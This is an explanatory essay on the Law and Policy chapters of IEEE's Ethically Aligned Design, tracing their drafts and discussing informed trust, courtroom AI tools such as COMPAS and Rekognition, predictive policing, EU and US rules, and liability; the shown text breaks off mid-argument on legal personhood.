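# The law and policy chapters of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

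## How the law and policy chapters were written

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a set of recommendations on how to design, use and govern artificial intelligence and robots. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional body that also issues technical standards. Volunteers from universities, companies, governments and civil society wrote the text in committees. They published two drafts for public comment, version 1 in December 2016 and version 2 in December 2017, and then a First Edition in 2019. Most of the First Edition's eleven chapters concern ethics and engineering practice. The last two, Policy and Law, cover what governments, legislators, courts and police should do.

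The volunteers belonged to the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative). IEEE launched it in April 2016 to get past both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology, and to show that attention to ethical values helps innovation. It is part of the IEEE Standards Association, which developed the Wi-Fi standard. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics and co-chaired one of the first committees, welcomed the project's international reach in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). He noted that most earlier efforts had been national.

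*Ethically Aligned Design* calls its subject "autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS, though version 1 used "AI/AS". IEEE's *Executive Summary* to version 2 explains that the term changed because nobody needs the term "artificial intelligence" to talk about technology that extends human intelligence or runs a robot, and because IEEE wanted one phrase to cover machine learning, robotics and intelligent systems engineering together. That breadth also has a drawback for legal purposes, since a program that scores defendants and a driverless car both count as A/IS, and a rule that suits one may suit the other badly.

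In the drafts, each committee divided its subject into "issues". Most committees in version 1 worded these as statements of a problem, but the Law Committee worded its issues as questions. Each issue is followed by a background passage, a list of recommendations and often some further reading. The drafts call these "candidate recommendations" so that nobody will take them for final. For example, one issue in the Law chapter of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the first draft, is how to design AI systems so as to guarantee legal accountability for harm. The background is that most laws assume a human being makes the final decision, which will be true less and less often. Seven recommendations follow, under a note inviting readers to choose any or all of them. A legislator who wanted a complete liability scheme would have had to put one together from these recommendations.

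### Havens and the committees

John C. Havens was the executive director of the Global Initiative throughout. The First Edition also lists him as a member of the Policy Committee, but not of the Law Committee, and as a co-chair of the committees on personal data and on well-being. His biography in version 1 mentions two books he wrote on technology and happiness and a senior post at a large public relations firm. A year before version 1 came out, he published an article in the online magazine Mashable titled "Creating a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence".

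The arguments in the two chapters belong to the committees, not to him. His place on the Policy Committee proves little about his views, since IEEE warned readers of version 1 that a name on a committee list showed only membership.

Kay Firth-Butterfield co-chaired both committees for version 2, the 2017 draft, working with Derek Jinks on Law and Philip Hall on Policy. Firth-Butterfield, an English barrister and part-time judge, was also vice-chair of the whole initiative and co-chaired its drafting committee, so she was involved in nearly all of the draft's material on law and government. By 2019, Nicolas Economou and John Casey chaired Law, and Peter Brooks and Mina Hanna chaired Policy. Over the same period, the Law chapter more than quadrupled in length and its main subject changed.

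### Three versions

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2016 | December 2017 | 2019 |
| Law chapter | 6 pages (89–94) | 16 pages (146–161) | 71 pages (211–281) |
| Policy text | 2-page notice of a new committee | A chapter | 13-page chapter (198–210) |
| General Principles | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Status of the advice | Candidate recommendations | Candidate recommendations | Recommendations |

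The 2016 Law Committee began by claiming that every ethical issue, at some level of generality, involves a legal one. Its example was the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Makers of driverless cars, it said, now had to ask which choice they could defend in law. The committee complained that few lawyers had entered the field. It then covered four issues in six pages: how to make systems accountable and verifiable, protect individual rights when governments use AI, assign legal responsibility for harm, and protect the integrity of personal data.

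The committee wanted every AI system to be able to show its user the process that led to an action, along with the assumptions and uncertainties behind it, but acknowledged in the same sentence that "this cannot be done currently". Legislators could not have enacted this as written, because no maker could have complied. It makes more sense as a target for designers. The committee also wrote that, given the abilities of AI at the time, such systems should "under no circumstances" make court decisions.

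Version 2 had a longer Law chapter with a different opening. The committee put the legal status of A/IS first, a subject that version 1 had not treated as an issue of its own. It kept the issues on government use, on harm, and on accountability and verifiability. The personal data issue disappeared from the chapter, probably because another committee already had a whole chapter on personal data. Two of the more concrete proposals in version 1 went as well:

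- A payment system modelled on workers' compensation. Victims would have had to show only an actual loss and reasonable proof that the AI caused it. In return for faster and easier payment they would have received less than a court might award.
- A basic rule for intellectual property. Where a person used an AI product to create something, that person would have been the author or inventor, with the same protection as for unaided work.

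IEEE also quietly softened at least one demand in the summary of version 2. In version 1, the committee held that parties, their lawyers and the courts must have access to "all data and information" that a government's AI systems generate and use. The summary added the word "reasonable" before "access". An agency or vendor could therefore argue that a request for access is unreasonable, for instance because it would expose trade secrets, and a judge would have to decide.

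The larger change came between version 2 and the First Edition. The earlier drafts had mainly treated law as a way to regulate A/IS. The 2019 Law chapter, which takes up about a quarter of the whole document and is more than twice as long as any other chapter, is mostly about the use of A/IS inside legal systems, by courts and police among others. The committee asked what evidence these users should ask for before relying on such tools, and discussed the conditions for what it called informed trust in them.

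Version 2's executive summary had a separate heading, "Transparency and Individual Rights", for government use of A/IS. Its points included access to data, rigorous testing, audit trails and third-party verification. IEEE dropped that heading from the First Edition's summary and wrote instead, in a single line, that standards of "transparency, competence, accountability, and evidence of effectiveness" should govern the development of A/IS. The committee built the new chapter around these four principles, which cover much of what version 2 had treated as separate issues of government use and verifiability. The chapter still discusses harm and legal status, but no longer at the front.

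The four principles also connect the Law chapter to the rest of the document through the General Principles, which apply to all A/IS. Version 2 had five General Principles. The First Edition has eight, adding data agency, effectiveness and competence. A lawyer might have predicted accountability and transparency, but effectiveness and competence are closer to an engineer's questions of whether the system works and whether the person running it knows how to use it. In 2019 these two became conditions for using A/IS in law as well.

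The 2017 summary in *Ethically Aligned Design* called for the general public to know who was making or supporting the ethical decisions of autonomous and intelligent systems "through investment". The 2019 summary does not call for disclosure of who pays, and it has no obvious replacement for this item.

The Policy chapter began with a different purpose from its final one. Version 1 had no such chapter, but it carried notices from four new committees, including one on "Effective Policymaking for Innovative Communities" (EpicAI). The other three notices, on classical ethics, mixed reality and affective computing (systems that detect or display emotion), match chapters of version 2. Policy is the obvious chapter to pair with the remaining notice, so EpicAI was almost certainly the Policy Committee under its first name. If so, the committee was already at work in December 2016.

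The notice is mainly about getting governments to use more A/IS. EpicAI's two issues were how public bodies could adopt A/IS more rapidly to improve their services, and how the public and private sectors could explore innovative uses together "without excessive limitations". The members also saw risks. They wanted policymakers close to product developers so that rules would stay practical, and industry close to policymakers so that narrow financial interests would not crowd out ethics.

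By 2019 the committee's emphasis had shifted from how governments could adopt the technology faster to whether they understood what they were buying. The summaries of version 2 and the First Edition each give five aims for policy, and two of the five differ. The First Edition replaces "Attain research and development leadership" with making governance and ethics core components of research, development, acquisition and use, and it replaces expertise in the workforce with expertise in government. It also moves human rights to the front of the list of things that policy should protect, and drops intellectual property from it.

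### Public comment

IEEE issued both drafts as requests for input. The public had twelve weeks, until 6 March 2017, to comment on version 1 and sent more than two hundred pages of feedback. IEEE's drafting group had meant to accept or review all of it directly but admitted that the volume had overwhelmed it. The group responded with more general changes. It started a glossary because readers had asked for consistent terms, and it recruited members from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, Iran and elsewhere because readers had found the draft too Western. Its membership grew from about 100 to more than 250 in a year.

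Unlike US government agencies making rules, the volunteers did not have to respond to the significant comments they received, so it is hard to trace particular comments into the text. In the one reported case on the legal side, feedback on version 1 was part of the reason legal status moved to the front of the Law chapter, according to Robotics Law Journal (2018).

The second round is easier to inspect because the initiative published the submissions as it received them, changing only the font and spacing. The contents list of IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* has just over seventy entries. Sixteen come from groups at the University of Virginia, mostly engineering students. Intel sent comments, as did the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Few of the individuals give a legal post or qualification, so the collection is a thin sample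 of what lawyers thought of the draft.

Two engineers nevertheless raised basic points about regulation. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, wrote that "trusting self-regulation has never been wise". He cited banking, car making, pharmaceuticals and tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend how to create unbiased third-party checks. The drafts had already partly addressed this. In version 1, the Law Committee suggested that lawmakers consider testing and approval by public agencies before a new system reaches the market, and the summary of version 2 called for systems that third parties can verify. Neither text settled who the third party should be or who would pay it, and the independence Nippoldt wanted is hard to secure until those questions are answered.

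Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, sent eighteen numbered comments, including an economic argument for liability law. Vlad wrote that engineers often know what good practice requires, but managers under schedule and cost pressure from customers and competitors do not let them follow it. He thought the best remedy would be legal and economic measures that make companies bear the health, safety and environmental costs of accidents, which now fall on other people. This is a serious challenge to a document about ethical design, because better-educated designers cannot change the incentives he describes.

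In another comment, by contrast, Vlad recommended generic, configurable systems that pass as much ethical responsibility as possible to the user, as with a knife. A manufacturer that followed this advice could argue that the user should pay for an accident.

### What kind of document it is

In the First Edition of Ethically Aligned Design, IEEE attributes the views to the authors and offers the recommendations "as guidance for consideration by governments, businesses, and the public at large". The document is not law, an IEEE standard or a statement of IEEE policy. The drafts carried broader disclaimers. In version 1, IEEE told readers that the text was not a code of conduct, a position statement or a formal report, that committee members might not have reached final consensus on it, and that anyone who needed professional services should hire a professional. IEEE's general counsel, Eileen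 Lach, had reviewed the whole draft and praised the initiative's work, but this did not make the draft IEEE's position.

The First Edition was meant to reflect firmer agreement. When version 2 came out, IEEE announced that the committees would vote on which candidate recommendations would become recommendations. The criteria had yet to be written, and the committees would use the Standards Association's rules for consensus. *Ethically Aligned Design* stated that the result would still not be an official IEEE position.

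Several of the General Principles can look binding because they use "shall", as in "A/IS shall be created and operated to respect, promote, and protect" human rights. In an IEEE standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a product must meet before its maker can claim to comply. But nobody certifies products against the "shall" statements in Ethically Aligned Design, and a company that ignores them breaks no rule.

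Members of the initiative could propose standards projects to IEEE, and separate working groups then took up those projects. There were three such projects when version 1 appeared and eleven by version 2, on subjects including transparency, algorithmic bias, data privacy and fail-safe design. Some of these bear on what the Law Committee wanted, especially audit trails and explanations. None of the eleven was about courts, policing, liability or legal status, so on those subjects the committees could only try to persuade the legislators, judges and agencies with the power to act.

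## When courts and police may rely on AI

In version 1 (2016), the Law Committee wrote that governments should not use a system that cannot give "an account of the law and facts essential to decisions or risk scores". Many risk-scoring tools would have failed this test. Under it, an agency could not, for example, conclude from statistics alone that a citizen had committed fraud.

The committee relied on the old public-law principle that a government that takes away someone's fundamental rights owes that person notice and a chance to be heard. Nobody can contest a decision without knowing which facts and rules produced it. The committee therefore wanted courts to be able to review every decision by a state authority, whether or not a machine was involved. It also said that people should be able to appeal to a human being if the software could not account for their circumstances, and that agencies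 should not automate a policy that had never gone through rulemaking. It wanted the software to leave an audit trail showing who recorded the facts, how they assessed them, and which rules were behind every "mini-decision".

These demands suit a program that follows written rules, such as one that calculates a welfare payment, but they suit a machine-learned risk score poorly, because the score comes from patterns in past cases and contains no legal rule for an audit trail to record. Where overseers could not inspect a system's logic, the committee accepted "alternative ways" of upholding transparency, along with risk assessment and rigorous testing. Version 2 kept the demands for testing and audit trails.

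### Informed trust

The First Edition has no such bar. The committee asked instead whether the people adopting a tool know enough about it. It expected A/IS to speed up fact-finding, provide a check on judges' errors, give cheap initial advice to a tenant in a dispute, and allow the release of more defendants who pose little danger.

Ethically Aligned Design warns against both uninformed adoption and uninformed avoidance of AI tools. Uninformed adoption means using a tool without controls, or for a purpose nobody has validated. Uninformed avoidance means distrusting all such tools, including safe ones, and so keeping a system that is "subject to human bias, inconsistency, and error".

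The committee did not consider all avoidance of AI a mistake. In an endnote, it distinguished people who ignore good information they could have had from people who hold off because the information does not exist, and it called the second course prudent. In 2019, the committee described such information as missing for the tools that matter most to defendants. Researchers had not agreed on how to measure whether a sentencing tool works, and no standard set out who was qualified to operate one. By the committee's reasoning, a judge who refused to look at risk scores that year had good grounds.

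Informed trust is the remedy for both mistakes. It rests on "a reasoned evaluation of clear and accurate information" about how effective a system is and how competent its operators are. The committee compared it to the trust people have when they board planes or take medicine. But passengers evaluate almost nothing themselves, because they rely on regulators to certify aircraft and license pilots. The committee proposed no equivalent regulator for courtroom software, so judges, police departments and purchasing officers would have to do most of the evaluation. The committee acknowledged that many of them lack the technical expertise.

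A legal system should adopt A/IS, in the committee's view, on four conditions:

- **Effectiveness.** Sound empirical evidence shows that the system is fit for its intended purpose.
- **Competence.** The creators specify the skills and knowledge that the system requires, and the operators meet those requirements.
- **Accountability.** Everyone involved, from designers to testers, maintains clear lines of responsibility for the outcome and is open to inquiry.
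- **Transparency.** People with a stake in the results have access to "pertinent and appropriate" information about how others designed, bought, ran and tested the system.

### Effectiveness and the document-search tests

Ethically Aligned Design calls a legal tool effective only if it solves a real problem without unacceptable damage to privacy or fairness. Accuracy on a set task is not enough. The committee compared such a tool to a herbicide, which has to kill weeds without harming other plants or the person spraying it.

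Ethically Aligned Design takes its model case from litigation. Parties to American lawsuits have to search their files for relevant documents, and lawyers used to do this by reading page by page. Email made that too slow and expensive. By 2008 vendors offered software to do most of the sorting, but few lawyers used it because they doubted they could defend the results in court. Between 2006 and 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the TREC Legal Track, a series of tests of whether such systems worked.

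The tests used two percentages. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, so a search that finds 700 of 1,000 relevant documents has 70% recall. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. If a search returns one irrelevant document for every two relevant ones, its precision is 67%.

A lawyer needs both recall and precision because either one alone is easy to inflate. If 1,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 are relevant, a program that returns the whole collection has perfect recall but 1% precision. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum. F1 is about 68% for the search with 70% recall and 67% precision, and about 2% for the program that returns everything.

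Some systems in the NIST tests scored 80% on both recall and precision. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) analysed data from the 2009 round and found that two teams using software had done better than NIST's official assessors could have done by reading the entire collection. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, drew on this study when he approved the use of such software in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

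This is good evidence, but it is narrower than the committee's enthusiasm suggests. The comparison covers two teams, and IEEE notes that scientifically trained experts designed, operated and measured both systems. A law firm that buys similar software and gives it to a junior associate may do much worse.

The people involved had also worked on document search themselves. *Machine Learning for Information Retrieval* (Cormack and Mojdeh, 2009) describes how Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo entered the 2009 exercise, using methods that had worked well on email spam. Nicolas Economou, who co-chaired the Law Committee, ran H5, a company that provided document search for litigation. Jason Baron, who co-wrote the overview of the 2009 tests, commented on the committee's draft. These ties don't make the scores wrong, since NIST ran the tests, but they may help explain why the committee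 used document search as its model for everything else.

Document search is a poor model for criminal justice because its results are unusually easy to measure. Lawyers can read a sample of the files and decide which ones are relevant. Nobody can check a sentencing tool that way. Records often show when a judge released someone who then committed a crime, but not when a judge jailed someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

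The committee explained this in an endnote. In another, it wrote that no system had been shown to consistently reproduce society's notions of fairness and keep up as they change. It urged "great discretion" before anyone relies on A/IS in sentencing or predictive policing. This is some of the most important advice in the chapter for a judge or a police chief, and it belongs in the recommendations.

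### Competence and the Rekognition test

Surgeons and pilots must qualify before they practice. In 2019, Ethically Aligned Design found no comparable standards for people who operate autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) in legal settings. Lawyers, prison officers and police departments mostly judged for themselves whether they were competent to use the technology.

Courts can misread even simple statistics. In a 2013 dispute over hip implants, *In re Biomet*, the judge took the figures to mean that a search had left behind "a comparatively modest number" of relevant documents. According to the committee, the same figures showed that the search had missed a substantial number.

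Its main example is Amazon Rekognition, a service that can compare faces. Police departments in Oregon and Florida were trying it out in 2018 when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested it by comparing public photos of every member of Congress with a database of 25,000 booking photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, roughly one in twenty, with people police had arrested. Nonwhite members were overrepresented among the false matches, though the committee thought nobody could judge the significance of this without knowing who was in the database.

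Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. The similarity threshold determines how strong a resemblance must be for the program to report a match. The ACLU had set it at 80%. Amazon recommended at least 99% for uses such as policing and expected a person to review each match before police acted on it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but tends to miss more people who are in the database, which is again the trade-off between precision and recall.

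The committee wrote that a police force that used Rekognition as the ACLU had would, in most legitimate cases, be guilty of "incompetent use". It also faulted Amazon for failing to state its guidelines prominently and clearly. Both criticisms are fair, but the committee gave no error rates for Rekognition at the recommended setting of 99%, so a police chief can learn from the case which setting to avoid but not how well the recommended one works.

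On competence, Ethically Aligned Design recommends that creators publish policies on what a system is for, what training its operators need and when they should override it. Creators should also build in safeguards, such as warnings or limits on what an inexperienced operator can do. Amazon, for instance, could have made its software refuse any police search below the recommended threshold.

None of this addresses the ACLU's main complaint. The ACLU wanted Congress to suspend police use of facial recognition until there were stronger safeguards against misuse and abuse, and skilled operators can abuse the technology at least as effectively as unskilled ones. The committee acknowledged in an endnote that competent use "does not preclude use for bad ends", such as surveillance that violates human rights.

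### Transparency and Blue CRUSH

The committee thought that some information about an AI system should be available only to certain people, and it drew up a table to help policymakers decide who should see what. The table lists fifteen kinds of information, from the developer's name to the complete source code, and four groups: operators, the people subject to a decision, a "public interest steward" and the general public. Fifty-nine of the sixty cells contain a question mark, and the other reads "N/A".

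The committee called the table a preliminary draft, meant only as an aid to reasoning, but it could have filled in the cells for questions it had already answered and left the hard ones blank. The first row concerns the fact that A/IS are in use, and in its discussion of competence the committee had recommended that governments notify anyone whose legal outcome the systems affect. Another row covers the results of effectiveness measurements, which the committee had said "must be open to scrutiny by experts and the general public".

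Source code is probably the hardest case for disclosure. Vendors claim it as a trade secret, and courts have sometimes accepted that, as in *State v. Loomis*. The committee argued that intellectual property deserves protection but should not block the limited disclosure people need to check whether a tool is effective, fair and safe. It also argued that good evidence of effectiveness can reduce the need to examine how the tool works. Similarly, a doctor learns whether a drug works from clinical trials, not from knowing how a factory makes it.

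The drug comparison shows how far the committee had moved since version 1. A drug trial measures results across many patients, but a defendant wants to know why a court treated them in a certain way, and even an accurate tool may not explain that. The committee did mention counterfactual explanations, which can be given without revealing the code. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they earned £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. A court could explain a risk score in a similar way. If a defendant learned that being ten years older would have produced a low score, defence counsel could at least argue about the use of age.

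For transparency in practice, the committee turned to Memphis. Crime there was rising faster than the national average in 2004, and in 2005 the police piloted Blue CRUSH, a program that used IBM software to predict where and when particular types of crime were likely. Commanders could then send patrol cars, stop more vehicles or put undercover officers in the area. The program went citywide in 2007. These are the results that IEEE reports:

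| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Overall crime by 2013 | Down by more than 30% |
| Violent crime by 2013 | Down by 20% |
| Cases solved by the Felony Assault Unit | Up from 16% to nearly 70% |
| Annual benefit, as estimated by Nucleus Research | About $7.2 million, at a cost of just under $400,000 |

These figures cannot show that the software reduced crime. They compare Memphis with its own past, and the program began after an unusually bad period, when some improvement was likely anyway. Crime also fell across the United States over those years. Even if the program helped, the police changed their patrols and tactics when they began using the predictions, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the extra police attention. A better test would have compared similar districts with and without the predictions, ideally assigned at random. The financial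 estimate has a related weakness, because it assumes that the program produced the results.

The evidence that Blue CRUSH was effective therefore did not meet the committee's own standard of "scientifically sound methods". The committee still wrote that the program "had helped" to reduce crime, and then discussed why the public accepted it.

The committee's explanation was that police and their university partner had held more than 200 community meetings, without which it doubted the program would have had enough public support. This is plausible, but the committee offered no evidence of what residents thought before or after. Research on predictive policing had raised concerns about bias, and the committee thought town-hall meetings would no longer be enough. It thought police should be ready to say whether their data reflect actual crime or only arrests, which depend on where officers already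 go, and that independent experts might need access to the data.

### The main recommendations

The chapter's broadest recommendation is that governments write procurement rules that encourage suppliers, especially those serving courts and police, to follow the four principles. Judges, lawyers and police officers should require suppliers to show that they do. This is probably the most usable idea in the chapter, because a court system can refuse to buy an untested product without waiting for a new law on AI. But "encourage" is too weak, since a contract could require the test results.

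Buyers would need test results to compare, so the committee also asked governments to fund ongoing public benchmarks like the NIST tests and to help create the data sets for them.

Ethically Aligned Design recommended that people be told when A/IS played a role in their case and be able to appeal to "the judgment of a competent human being". Notice is easy to give, and every other protection depends on it, since people can't challenge a tool they don't know about. The appeal is less secure than it sounds, because a judge who reviews a "high risk" score has already seen it. The committee itself warned of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. An appeal would protect people better if the reviewer first reached a view without the score, but the committee did not suggest this.

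The public interest steward from the table would examine sensitive material, such as source code, and report the answers without revealing the details. This could break a deadlock between a vendor and a critic, but the defendant would have to trust someone else's inspection. The committee objected to that kind of arrangement in a 2017 lawsuit against New York City, where a judge privately reviewed the validation results for a document search and found them satisfactory. It said the other side could have no confidence in results it could not examine. The committee had a basis for treating the cases differently, since validation results are mostly numbers that reveal no secrets. But a defendant facing prison has a stronger claim to test the evidence than a party in a dispute over documents.

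Finally, the committee wanted legal protection for whistleblowers who report that a system does not work as its makers claim or that an agency is misusing it. Its example is a person who reports that a law enforcement agency is using facial recognition illegally or unethically. Outsiders would have little chance of discovering such misuse.

### Could the principles justify any use?

The committee required its four principles to be "individually necessary and collectively sufficient", so that trust requires all four and nothing else. Further down the same page, it dropped the requirement that each principle be necessary. It wrote that where a well-established measure shows that a tool works, the other principles "may not be necessary to establish trust".

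The two statements cannot both be true. The committee also said in an endnote that A/IS should not be adopted in the legal system unless all of the conditions are met. The most charitable reading is that all four always apply but need different amounts of attention for different tools. A contract-drafting tool may need little operator training, while a tool that assesses flight risk may need a lot. That would be a sensible rule, but a vendor with one impressive accuracy figure could quote the looser sentence and decline to disclose anything else.

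The claim that the four principles are sufficient raises a larger problem. The committee explained in an endnote that it had deliberately not decided in advance which uses of A/IS a legal system should accept. By its reasoning, people can trust the deployment of any system that meets the desired threshold on each principle. Suppose a government builds a system to sentence offenders with no judge involved. Tests show that its sentences are more consistent than those of judges, trained staff run it, named officials answer for it, and anyone can inspect the results. The four principles do not clearly rule this system out, although Version 1 would have, at least given the abilities of AI at the time.

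The committee counted harm to privacy and fairness under effectiveness, so a system that harmed either could be judged ineffective. It recommended allowing appeals to a human, and it said its principles should aid public debate about where autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) belong, not replace it. But it declined to choose a definition of fairness, so whoever sets the threshold also decides what counts as fair. And although it described A/IS as "nonethical agents, incapable of empathy" that might miss the spirit of the law, it did not limit their use for that reason.

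A court can use the principles to determine whether a tool will do what its makers promise. But it is up to legislators to decide whether the state should do that thing at all, even if the tool does it reliably.

### Current rules in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, police may not use AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone whether a particular person will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. Both restrictions have applied since 2 February 2025. A program like Blue CRUSH, which predicts where and when crimes will happen, would generally fall outside the ban on predictions about individuals.

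The "high-risk" category, one level below the bans, includes many police tools, as well as systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The requirements for this category cover accuracy, documentation, instructions for users and human oversight. They resemble the committee's principles but will be legally binding.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of this kind do not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards meant to help companies comply.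 By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Law Committee had asked industry associations to develop standards for measuring effectiveness, and the European experience suggests that developing standards takes a long time even when the law supports it.

American courts rely more on general rules of evidence. In federal trials, Rule 702 requires a party offering expert testimony to show that the expert probably used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably. This covers much of what the committee meant by effectiveness and competence. In 2025 the federal judiciary sought public comment on a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same test when a party offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it. But the federal rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings, where judges are most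 likely to see a risk score.

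## Liability for harm and legal personhood for machines

When a machine causes harm, people often confuse accountability, liability and legal personhood. In the Law chapter, accountability is the ability to work out who was responsible for an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to answer for the harm, usually by paying for it. Legal personhood would let the machine itself owe that duty, hold rights and go to court. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. Investigators might trace the accident to a supplier's faulty sensor, the law might still make the delivery company pay, and neither would require treating the robot as a person.

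*Ethically Aligned Design* also uses "accountability" in another sense. General Principle 6, titled "Accountability," requires A/IS to give "an unambiguous rationale" for their decisions. This is separate from legal responsibility, since a system could explain a decision while its vendor and operator each denied responsibility for the result, or a vendor could accept full responsibility for a system that nobody can explain. For legal accountability, *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends under the same principle that legislatures and courts clarify liability before a system reaches the market, where possible, and that a register always show who is legally responsible for it. Creators and operators would also register the system's intended use, training data, algorithms and optimization goals.

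### Why responsibility gets lost

The 2019 Law Committee argued that people can't trust a system if no one is responsible for what it does. Builders and buyers of such a system have less reason to be careful, and the people it affects can't get answers or have errors corrected.

Ethically Aligned Design identifies two obstacles to assigning responsibility for harm. The first is opacity. A model may draw on millions of data points and change as it learns, so it is hard to trace an effect to its cause. The second is that designers, analysts, testers and operators all contribute to the outcome, and some contributors may have written open-source components years earlier for another purpose. In one example, a judge imposes a long sentence because a flawed tool overstated the risk of reoffending. The error might lie with the designer, the person who chose the data, the prosecutors who presented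 the score, or the judge who did not know what to ask. According to the document, the answer to who is responsible is too often "It's hard to say", which in practice means that either no one is responsible or everyone is.

Ethically Aligned Design mostly proposed better record-keeping. Designers would record where each component came from and specify what operators must do, and operators would document their compliance. Vendors and buyers would assign responsibility in their contracts. Courts and police forces might put an official in charge of their autonomous and intelligent systems or set up a review board, and a police board would include groups representing both defendants and victims of crime. All parties would cooperate with audits.

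These steps are sensible, but they help more when responsibility is spread across many contributors than when a system is opaque. Good records can show that a police force skipped a test, but not which part of a trained model produced a wrong score. Contracts are also limited because they bind only the parties who sign them. A vendor in a strong bargaining position could make a police force accept all the responsibility, and a person the police wrongly arrested would have no say in it.

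Legislators can make one party pay whether or not anyone can prove fault, as many countries do for defective products. Victims then get compensation even if nobody ever finds the mistake that caused the harm. Ethically Aligned Design does not go this far in its recommendations on accountability. It advises adopters and operators to understand their potential liability, but acknowledges that many of the legal questions "remain unsettled".

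### *State v. Loomis*

The committee illustrated accountability with *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting that hit no one. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. The program rated Loomis high risk on all three of its measures. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years' confinement followed by five years of supervision.

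Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the report, but not how the program weighed them. He argued that this kept him from testing the score's accuracy, that the score described a group rather than him, and that the program should not have used his sex.

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, they reasoned, and could dispute both the answers and the resulting scores. But they also limited what later judges could do. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing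 COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept its method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring;
- Northpointe developed it for prison and parole officials, not for sentencing.

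The committee's main discussion of the case mentions none of these limits or warnings, even though they put some of the committee's own ideas about competent use into practice. The committee also wrote that the court relied partly on access to studies validating the tool. But the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited a favourable study from New York and conflicting ones from California, and said it was in no position to judge the science.

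The committee's better criticism concerns how COMPAS treated sex. The state said that the program only compared men with other men, while Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The justices held that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The committee called this a paradox, since Loomis could not examine how the program used that information. The criticism is fair, but disclosure might not have changed the ruling on this issue, because the justices also held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

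It is hard to tell whether COMPAS changed the sentence. The judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, and the justices accepted that the judge gave them "little or no weight". But because of anchoring, a judge who has seen a high score can easily find independent reasons that support it.

The case is also an odd example of responsibility getting lost among many people, because everyone's part was fairly clear. Northpointe built the tool, and the state's corrections department adopted it in 2012. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence, but the prosecutor then argued that they were factors in choosing one, and the judge cited them in open court. Loomis's problem was that he had no way to examine the method.

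### Early proposals on liability

The drafts dealt more directly with who should pay. In version 1, the committee proposed that no AI agent should be used without an identity tag linking it to someone legally responsible. It suggested that regulators might require any system "that could be held liable" to be backed by enough capital or an insurance guarantee. It also asked lawmakers to stop businesses from using AI to avoid liability. None of the committee's seven recommendations in that version mentions product liability, the branch of law that victims of a faulty machine would probably try first.

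The reference to a liable system is puzzling, since only a legal person can be liable and version 1 did not discuss personhood. The committee may only have meant that someone should set money aside for each system. That would require no change in the system's legal status, just as a car must be insured but its owner holds the policy.

Version 1 also advised states not to assign liability automatically to whoever turns the AI on. The committee thought the person overseeing it was usually a better choice. But its next recommendation was that systems meant for convenience, such as driverless cars, should not require human oversight. If a driverless car injured someone, there might be no overseer, and the passenger who started it would not automatically be liable. The manufacturer, an insurer or the compensation scheme the committee also proposed would have to pay. This may well be the right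 result, but the committee did not connect the two recommendations or say which of the three should pay first.

According to *Ethical Robot Design v.2* (Dent-Spargo, 2018), version 2 recommended that lawyers identify which laws would stop working properly when a machine makes the decision. Version 1 had made the same recommendation. By 2019, the recommendations on accountability and legal status included neither the identity tag nor the insurance guarantee, though the register under General Principle 6 would serve much of the tag's purpose.

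### The committee's case against personhood

Legal status entered the document with version 2, shortly after Saudi Arabia had announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia. The 2019 committee gave a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some A/IS resemble people in their autonomy and intellectual abilities, and some lawmakers have asked whether they should be more than property.
2. The essential feature of full legal personhood is the ability to sue and be sued. A legal person can make binding agreements, enforce its own rights and answer for violating the rights of others.
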